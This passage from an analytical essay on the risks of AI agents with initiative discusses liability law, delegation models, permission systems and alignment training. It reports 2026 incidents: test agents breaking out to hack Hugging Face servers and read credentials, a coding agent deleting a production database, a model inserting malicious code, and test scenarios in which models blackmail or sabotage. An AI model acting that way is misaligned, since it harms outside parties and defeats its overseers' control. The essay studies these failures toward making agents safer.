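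So builders do get hurt, but the agents directly caused only the break-in. The other losses came about because OpenAI chose to pause and governments chose to investigate. A less cautious company in a country with weaker regulators would have avoided most of them. How much a builder suffers therefore depends partly on how other people respond. None of these losses came close to ruining OpenAI, whereas Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt.

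### What other people lost

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account at another service. None of those affected had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Other tests also affected people who hadn't agreed to take part. An agent pressured a volunteer during the AI Security Institute's evaluation, and Anthropic's models sent the police a fake tip during testing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions the fake tip.

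Users are in a different position, because they get something in return for the risk and can decide how much access to give. PocketOS chose to use the coding agent that deleted its database in nine seconds, but the car rental businesses that use its software did not choose the agent. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent deleted the data using a key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS may not have realised how much access it had given.

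Users who dislike the risk can pay less, demand a guarantee or stop using the product, but outsiders can't bargain and usually learn of the risk only after something has gone wrong. Economists call the harm a deal causes to people outside it a negative externality, and that term describes most of the harm in the 2026 incidents better than "dangerous to their builders" does.

### Will self-interest keep builders careful?

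If dangerous machines hurt their builders, perhaps builders can be trusted not to make them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, defends a version of this argument. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would do more for safety than making creators "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent's argument is more careful than a plain appeal to self-interest, since he relies on courts to make builders pay for harm to others.

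Without that help, self-interest can fail to stop a builder from doing serious harm. Suppose a project would gain its builder 10 and has an expected harm of 30, a fifth of which would fall on the builder. The builder expects to lose 6 and gain 10, so it goes ahead. Other people can expect to lose 24, which leaves a net loss of 20 after counting the builder's gain of 4. With these figures, the builder would hold back only if it bore more than a third of the harm.

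Builders also have to recognise a danger before self-interest can protect them from it. OpenAI had a strong reason to guard its own passwords, but its agents still read them. Optimism makes this worse when there are several builders. Suppose five companies could each gain 10 from the same project, and they estimate the harm to themselves at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. The average estimate is 12, which is more than the gain, but the two most optimistic companies expect to benefit and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

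#### When the harm would reach everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a disaster that kills everyone, builders included. In that case the missing premise is certainly true, and the builders cannot leave the loss to others. The people in charge therefore have a much stronger personal reason to be careful than they would if they bore only a fifth of the loss, as in the example.

Sharing the risk doesn't give builders the same interests as everyone else. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. That is 80 million expected deaths, but an executive who thinks only of himself counts just a 1% chance of his own. He might accept that for enormous wealth or a place in history, while almost everyone else would bear the same risk for a much smaller benefit. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter him further, because if the project killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

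#### When rivals would go ahead anyway

Competition can lead a builder to take a risk that it would refuse if it were alone. Suppose two companies could each gain 10, and a disaster would cost each of them an expected 15, whether one or both of them went ahead. This is how one of them would fare:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 0 | −15 |
| Builder goes ahead | −5 | −5 |

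The builder does better to hold back if the rival does too, but if the rival goes ahead, the builder will suffer the harm anyway and may as well have the gain. If the rival goes ahead with probability p, holding back is worth −15p, which is better than the −5 from going ahead only if p is below one in three. Both companies would prefer that neither went ahead, but each has to be fairly confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

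Companies that use the excuse "they would do it anyway" assume that a second project adds no further harm. If it doubled the expected harm, going ahead alongside the rival would leave the builder with 10 − 30 = −20, which is worse than the −15 it would get by holding back. Companies that use the excuse ought to explain why their own project adds so little harm.

OpenAI has said that such pressure affects it. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, and has proposed shared safety checks. This fits the example, in which each company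 would gladly hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

But an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, which is why Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to make one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He has a point, since an agreement that delays a dangerous model could also protect the companies from competition. Someone outside the companies would have to check what they had agreed to.

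OpenAI's pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always keep a company from stopping, because OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals. But the pauses were short, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time before moving on.

### How the law assigns responsibility

The law can make a builder count a larger share of the harm. If courts could make the builder in the first example compensate everyone harmed, it would count all 30 and drop the project. Whether courts can do this depends on the legal rule.

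Under an old rule about principals and agents, an employer generally has to pay for the harm an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. The rule doesn't apply when employees go off on business of their own. An OpenAI employee who hacked Hugging Face to pass an exam the company had set would arguably still have been on the job. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

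However, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it. On that view, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing doesn't apply. The main US hacking law is also hard to apply, because prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knowingly accessed a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the current law.

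#### Negligence

Under negligence law, builders have to pay for a harm if they caused it by failing to take reasonable care and should have foreseen that general kind of harm. So a builder that knows its agents break out of test environments can't avoid liability by saying it didn't know which company they would attack.

OpenAI would find it hard to claim it was surprised. According to Axios, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. By that reasoning, each incident leaves the next builder less able to call such behaviour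 unforeseeable or to use the first half of premise 3 as a defence.

A victim who sues for negligence has to identify what the builder should have done differently, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company and the industry has few settled standards of care. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would help a little by making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

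#### Strict liability

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out has to pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. Under the *Restatement*'s modern test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. This is close to asking whether the activity is inherently dangerous, meaning that precautions cannot reduce the risk enough.

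The difference from negligence is easiest to see if the builder in the first example can take a precaution. Suppose it costs 3 and lowers the expected harm from 30 to 20, and suppose that courts work perfectly and the builder can pay:

| Rule | What the builder does | Builder's result | Everyone's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Goes ahead without the precaution | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
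| Negligence | Goes ahead with the precaution | 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 | 10 − 3 − 20 = −13 |
| Strict liability | Drops the project | 0 | 0 |

Without liability, the builder has no reason to take a precaution that costs it 3 and reduces its own losses by only 2. Negligence law makes the builder careful, but a careful builder owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it still has no reason to ask whether the project should go ahead.

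Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. He also argues that builders should have to carry insurance. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would likewise make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

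Weil also addresses disasters so bad that nobody could sue afterward. He wants courts to charge builders for them in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the builder had been running a much larger risk. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, more than the builder could ever pay. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same project has a 1 in 10 chance of a minor accident costing $1 million, a court could make the builder count the larger risk by adding $1 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, since a 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 billion also comes to $100 million.

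That would be hard in practice, because the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and these would be a thousand times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, whereas Weil would award them even without malice or recklessness.

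Strict liability can also stop good projects. If customers got 20 of benefit beyond what they paid for the project with its precaution, the project would produce a total gain of 7 instead of a loss of 13, but a builder that had to pay for all the harm would still lose 13 and would drop it. A subsidy could correct this if a government could measure the benefit. Defendants can also argue that AI is in very common use, but courts might decide that the relevant activity is training the most advanced models, which only a few companies do.

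The incidents of 2026 also support Weil's case for strict liability less than they may appear to. If better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, it was an ordinary failure of care, which negligence law already covers. The victims also lost data and working time, but the *Restatement*'s test concerns physical harm. That case rests more on what future systems might do despite good precautions.

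### Is anyone responsible when a machine learns?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought the problem was more basic than which legal rule to choose. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it would be unjust to blame the maker and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

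Matthias sets the standard of knowledge too high. A zoo cannot predict when its tiger will bite or whom, but it knows what tigers are like and decides to keep one. Similarly, a builder who cannot predict an agent's actions still decides whether to run it, what to connect it to and who watches it. Strict liability avoids his objection more directly, because it requires payment even when no one is to blame. His argument still has some force when applied to punishment. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

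Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people share it. At PocketOS, the agent broke rules the company had written for it, the company had left a powerful key within the agent's reach, and the cloud platform deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who sets a system's default behaviour, from the deployer, who grants access, and the user, who makes the request. Any of them might have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others.

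Ferguson rejects the idea of a gap. Press reports paraphrase him as saying that AI agents are not independent actors. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, where he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea "that they have wills and desires of their own". He added that in many of the cases where companies had announced that agents broke loose, the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared the tools to a hammer and said the man who swings it should answer for it.

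Like Samuel, who said that a machine is not a genie, Ferguson claimed that agents have no will of their own, and he may well be right. But he also claimed that they were following instructions, which is wrong about the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents went beyond their instructions. Ferguson said this only of "a lot of" cases, so the attack doesn't refute him, but he needs a different reason for holding OpenAI responsible.

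Ferguson had supplied one two years earlier, Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, when he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson held the maker of a product with lawful uses liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. That case concerned misuse by customers, but the same standard could apply to a builder whose agents exceed their instructions. After July, any company that runs capable agents with weak isolation has reason to know what they might do, whether or not it told them to.

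Ferguson's statements are not law, and the FTC's powers are limited. To call a practice unfair, the agency has to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and the attack on Hugging Face had little visible effect on consumers.

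## Can builders keep a system's initiative and limit the danger?

Courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, but builders can act earlier by deciding how much initiative to give a system and what limits to put around it. Managers face the same decision when they delegate work, and economists have a simple model of it.

### When delegation pays

The model comes from Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) and Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). Suppose the bottle factory's controller could decide how many bottles to make each day. The right number depends on orders and breakdowns that the owner cannot see when he writes his instructions. This number, in thousands of bottles, varies around its average with a standard deviation of s. The loss from a mistake is its size squared, so missing by 10 is four times as bad as missing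 by 5.

If the owner orders the average number every day, the average squared error is s². If the controller sees the circumstances and chooses the number itself, but always makes b too many, the squared error is b². Initiative therefore gives the smaller error when b is smaller than s. With s = 10 and b = 4, the average squared error is 100 under the fixed instruction and 16 when the controller chooses.

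The owner could also ask the controller what it sees and then decide for himself. If the controller answered honestly, this would eliminate the loss, apart from the owner's time. But a controller that always aims for 4 more than the owner wants has a reason to exaggerate, so he can't trust an exact figure. Suppose the right number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range about 35 wide, which gives s = 10. The controller can then credibly tell him only whether the right number is fairly low or fairly high.

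Holmström also studied a compromise in which the subordinate chooses freely within limits. The best limit here is a ceiling 4 below the top of the range, because it prevents some of the overproduction on the busiest days.

| Who decides | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The owner, by a fixed instruction | 100 |
| The owner, after a report from a controller that may exaggerate | 41 |
| The controller | 16 |
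| The controller, up to the ceiling | 13.5 |

These figures leave out disasters. Suppose a controller with initiative also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of doing something that causes a loss of 100,000. This adds 100 to its average daily loss, bringing it to 116, which is more than the loss under the fixed instruction.

Correcting the controller's lean alone would not reverse this, since even with b = 0 the cost would be 100, the same as for the fixed instruction. If the owner instead limits what the controller can reach, so that the worst accident costs 10,000, the total falls to 26. Making the disaster ten times rarer would work equally well, but it is much harder to confirm. An electrician can test a limit on the machinery in an afternoon, whereas by the calculation that engineers use for test kilometres, the owner would need about 30,000 days without a disaster, or 82 years,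 to be 95% confident that the chance was below one in 10,000.

The example overstates the case against initiative by assuming that fixed instructions never cause disasters. The self-driving car that obeys "stop" in the middle of the highway could cause one. But the example also understates the danger, because it gives the controller the same small bias every day. In Lim and Neo's tests, how often agents overstepped depended heavily on the situation, so a builder who has measured an agent's bias on one task knows little about its bias on the next.

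### Limiting what a system can reach

A builder or user can limit an agent by telling it what not to do, or by setting up the computer so that the agent can't do it. Summer Yue relied only on telling her agent to wait before it deleted her email. If her account had kept deleted messages in a folder for 30 days, she could have restored everything the agent deleted.

The AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Builders can also limit what a model knows. Anthropic has studied a training method that confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules, which the builder can switch off.

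These limits can work whatever the system's goals are, but only if people set them correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models got onto the internet because somebody had misconfigured a test environment run by another organisation.

Writing limits that cover every tool an agent might use is also difficult. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. An AI model reads each tool's description and labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and the program then applies the user's rule for that kind of action. When Yan simulated rules that each banned one kind of action, the program missed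 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring doubtful cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. The test included many deliberately ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower, but Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Asking first

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that asked their users a question overstepped less often. But asking protects people only if they refuse the requests they should refuse. Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, measured how often people refused such requests.

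The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

One group of participants approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

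| Who set the limits | Average number of requests to the user | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, one action at a time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI reviewer, then user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User, by rules written beforehand | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that they trailed the people who decided every action by 20.1 percentage points. They trailed the group with the AI reviewer by 14.5 points, but that gap could be due to chance once Yan allowed for the number of comparisons.

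The rules gave little protection because most of them only required the assistant to ask first, and participants usually agreed when it did. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 when asked. The day's tasks never required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. They couldn't know in advance that the tasks wouldn't require it, and caution about "never" was reasonable, since such rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks did require.

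The AI reviewer had referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, so the failures in that group were all human errors. People who wrote rules were less well protected than the others but felt about as much in control.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Someone who accepts the assistant's offer of $12 travel insurance has authorised it and may be glad of it. When the assistant asked 31 rule-writers whether it should call the airport to confirm a flight, all of them said yes. But rule-writers also approved some actions that they had said, before the simulated day, the assistant should never take. They had to decide on such an action in 56 cases and approved it in 24.

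The participants had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. The study also can't explain why people approved more requests after writing rules. Even so, refusals help even if they don't prevent every disaster. If the factory owner stopped 60% of disasters, initiative would cost 16 + 40 = 56 instead of 116. As in the off-switch game, the benefit depends on how much a person's decision reveals about what is good for them, so there is little benefit in asking someone who agrees to nearly everything.

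Yan suggests that permission systems should learn narrower rules from people's decisions, such as always allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients. For actions that users can undo, a short countdown could replace the question, and the agent would go ahead unless the user cancelled. This would leave users more attention for questions about actions they can't undo.

### Looking for hazards in the whole system

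Permissions and questions help only if they are in the right places. Engineers in safety-critical industries look for those places using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control that can happen even when no part has broken. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to systems that contain AI. They stress that a hazard might arise even when every AI in a system works exactly as trained.

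Applied to line 3 of the bottle factory, the method has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is an injured engineer, and the hazard is that line 3 can move while somebody is working inside it.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The owner instructs the controller, the controller starts and stops the lines, and a maintenance schedule shows which lines are under repair.
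3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. Somebody might give it at the wrong time, fail to give it, or let it continue for too long or too short a time. Here, the unsafe command is to start line 3 during a repair.
4. Work out why that could happen. The controller might be trying to raise output, or the schedule might show that the repair is over because nobody has updated it.

The same remedy works for both causes in the last step, even though they are unrelated. If the engineer locks the power supply off and keeps the key, line 3 stays still regardless of the controller's goals or beliefs.

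Wiener argued that fail-safe devices are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised. STPA partly answers this objection because it starts from the losses to be prevented, and a factory can hurt somebody in far fewer ways than its software can go wrong. But people still have to imagine the unsafe commands and their causes, and they can miss some.

Chin and colleagues divide control into four requirements, which helps to locate the faults. People need the ability to set and revise their goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinates whose goals fit their own. Yue's loop failed when she tried to intervene, and the AI Security Institute's loop failed at sensing.

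STPA has a long record in engineering. Barrett and colleagues offer a worked example for AI, about an intelligence agency that uses agents to watch chats, but they give no evidence that the method has prevented accidents with AI. Their version covers a simple system with one controller. They defer work on systems with many agents, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face, and on systems that modify their own training. They also do not try to address misalignment or decide whether anyone should build a more capable system.

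### Training a system to use its initiative well

Builders also try to train systems to recognise limits that nobody has written down, and two companies have published their aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It wants Claude to look for ways to keep working on long tasks without waiting for people, but to take special care before doing anything destructive. When Claude runs into an obstacle, such as a test it can't pass or a permission it doesn't have, it should be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply or that the situation isn't real. It may simply report that it can't do the task.

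OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on agreeing on limits in advance. A system that works on its own should stay within an agreed scope that sets which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. It should not adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting credentials.

Training a model to follow such a document is harder than writing it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The tests used fictional situations in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time.

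| Additional training | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations, with responses that avoid the harmful action | 15% |
| Similar situations, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises people facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of good behaviour alone, and much more from responses that explained why one course was better than another. The advice conversations used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of situations and worked just as well, even though the dilemma was the person's and the model had nothing to decide for itself. The quality of the explanations also mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution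 better, the rate rose to 19%.

More importantly, training on the advice conversations improved both the test scores and the results of separate, broader audits, whereas training on situations like those in the tests improved only the test scores. A builder who trained only on the test situations would have made the model look safer than it was, and could no longer have relied on the tests to detect the problem.

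Kutasov and colleagues think the original model behaved badly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when it had to act, it relied on what it had learned earlier from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The model's worse behavior when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude supports this explanation. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail.

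*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which description of the intended values they had been trained on beforehand. Builders can use such descriptions to steer a model, but the finding also shows, as the CoinRun experiment did, that examples alone don't determine what a model learns.

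These results are good evidence that training can make harmful initiative much rarer in situations like the ones tested. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and that they cannot rule out situations in which a model with perfect scores would still do harm.

Such situations arose within months. Anthropic had applied these methods to all its models since Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, but Mythos 5 still tried to slip malicious code into a real project in July 2026. Anthropic blamed that incident and its own three incidents partly on poor operational security, and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The constitution had warned against motivated reasoning six months earlier. Other developers have similar trouble. Anthropic also published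 case studies that July of models from several companies sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Systems that answer but do not act

Another way to limit the danger is to build systems that have intelligence but no initiative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and colleagues, proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would account for uncertainty. The system would be designed to explain the world, not to change it or please anyone, so it would have no goal that switching it off could block.

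In the delegation example, this is the controller that reports honestly and leaves the decision to the owner. It has no reason to exaggerate, so the owner benefits from its information without its bias or the disaster. The proposal suits work whose value lies in the answer, such as a mathematical proof.

Gwern Branwen made the standard objection nine years earlier in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that a system that waits for a person to carry out each step is slower than one that acts on its own, so businesses that use agents will outcompete those that don't. Agents will also often give better answers, in Branwen's view, because they can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how long to think.

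Users may prefer agents even when society as a whole would be better off without them. Suppose the factory owner loses 30 in time and effort by acting on an honest controller's reports. An agent with the lean and the risk of disaster has an expected loss of 116, but if outsiders bear 90 of the 100 expected from disasters, the owner counts only 26 and chooses the agent. Liability law or regulation could change his choice. It would be harder to stop him from turning a controller that only reports into an agent, since a short program that feeds its answers to a set of tools can do this.

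Answers can do harm too, if people act on bad ones or ask for help with a crime. The 2025 paper is a plan for research, so it leaves open whether anyone can train a system that has no goals but is as capable as the agents it would compete with. Bengio and colleagues don't expect such a system to replace every agent. They suggest that it could also estimate whether an agent's proposed action would do harm, which would be useful even if most customers kept buying agents.

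### Why the risk was low in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons to think the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first is that they probably aren't very good at acting covertly. The report also argues that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent much of the harm from any that did occur. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

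Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

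Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. More access might have given them either more or less reason to trust the safeguards.

If they are right, builders are working to remove what was the main protection in the summer of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, suggests that protection was already weakening. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

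The other protections also need to be stronger for a more capable agent, because it is likelier to find a gap in a network filter and can do more with whatever access it has. It may also be better at judging what its user would want and so overstep less often, but that doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of a disaster. Builders who want to give their next models as much freedom as the last therefore can't rely on the same low estimate of risk. They need evidence that their limits and training will work on a model able to do serious harm, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not find that evidence in Anthropic's report.

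## Is the danger different in kind from that of other technologies and of human agents?

People and animals can also act beyond their instructions. An employee settles a complaint that no manual covers, a child climbs a fence that nobody mentioned, and a sheepdog works out how to head off a stray. Companies often outgrow their founders' purposes. Yet people don't generally call it inherently dangerous to hire employees, raise children, train dogs or start companies. If Wiener's argument implies that it is, it proves too much. Wiener compared machines with slaves, but ordinary employment is a harder comparison for his argument because it usually goes well.

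In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ruined Barings, one of London's oldest banks, with hidden trades that lost £827 million. All four premises were true of him, and so was the unstated one, since the harm fell on his employer. But nobody concluded that banks should stop hiring traders. Leeson had also been running the office that was supposed to check his trades, and the obvious lesson was to give the two jobs to different people.

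The objection therefore refutes the view that initiative alone makes the risk unacceptable. It doesn't show that AI agents are as safe as employees, because cases like Leeson's are rare for reasons that may not apply to AI agents.

### What makes people safe enough to employ

Most employees would refuse to defraud a stranger even if their manager had forgotten to forbid it. AI models have also learned a lot about what people consider wrong, and training can make them act on it more often. But about 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI, and none of them told a human about the attack on Hugging Face. Groups of people go along with wrongdoing too. Between 2011 and 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over accounts that customers had never asked for. Many of those employees had opened the accounts to meet sales targets. Some of their colleagues did complain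 to the bank and to journalists.

Children and dogs have had longer than AI models to earn trust. Parents extend a child's freedom over nearly two decades, and a small child can't do much damage. Breeders have selected dogs over many generations for willingness to work with people. Builders also select for cooperation when they train a model, but they may replace it within months, before anyone has much experience with it.

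People are also slow, and each can be in only one place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as one hazard that agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than human reviewers can properly examine. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Registrations are a poor guide to how many agents were active, but no employer could recruit people nearly that fast.

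Some employees behave well only because they fear punishment. An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and several of OpenAI's agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. Builders could perhaps train a system to dread being shut down, but that would give it a reason to resist them. They can instead retrain it, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. Retraining may change its behaviour more thoroughly than dismissal changes an employee's. Making the builders legally liable is a more useful deterrent than threatening the system.

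The biggest difference is that employees mostly go wrong one at a time, while copies of one agent can all go wrong together. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing something seriously harmful. On average, one does so each year. If they act independently, the chance that ten or more do so in the same year is about one in nine million. Suppose the firm then replaces them with 1,000 copies of one agent. The copies share a flaw, and in one year out of a thousand something triggers it in all of them. The average is still one harmful act a year, but all thousand happen in the same year, and the firm may not survive them.

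Copies of a model are also poor checks on one another. If two people each miss one bad request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if two copies miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through.

Ordinary software already fails in this way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how eight F-22 fighter jets lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The same software fault affected every jet, whereas eight human navigators would not all have got lost at the same point.

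AI agents are less uniform than that, because copies of one model can behave differently in different circumstances. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent tends to overstep on the same tasks each time, and Vaid found that cheating can spread from one agent to another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad behaviour spreads faster among agents that are too similar and too closely linked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the risk of correlated failures to grow as systems with many agents become more common, but notes little evidence of such failures in deployed systems so far.

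Organisations can lose other protections when agents hand work to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an agent tends to assume somebody has approved the requests it receives, and that there may be no single record of the whole job. *EAIR* (2026) also looks for failures at these handovers, where a safeguard the organisation depends on may disappear. A human clerk who receives an odd request can at least ask someone about it.

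In some ways agents are easier to supervise than people. A builder can test an agent in the same situation a thousand times and read much of its reasoning before relying on it, and can later withdraw every copy on the same day. No employer can do this with staff. But these advantages help only if builders use them, and the reasoning is useful only as long as it reflects what the agent is doing.

### Hilts, banisters and aircraft

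The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov made the same objection from an engineer's point of view. He was tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker, and pointed out that people put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers. He saw robots as tools too, so he expected their makers to give them safeguards.

The safeguards in Asimov's stories were the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm people, must obey orders unless that would harm someone, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. These laws are less like a knife's hilt than they seem, because someone has to define "harm", whereas a hilt or a locked power switch on a factory line protects people without a definition. Many of his plots depend on gaps in the laws. In *Runaround* (1942), a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium because a casually worded order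 to fetch some exactly balances an unusually strong instruction to protect itself.

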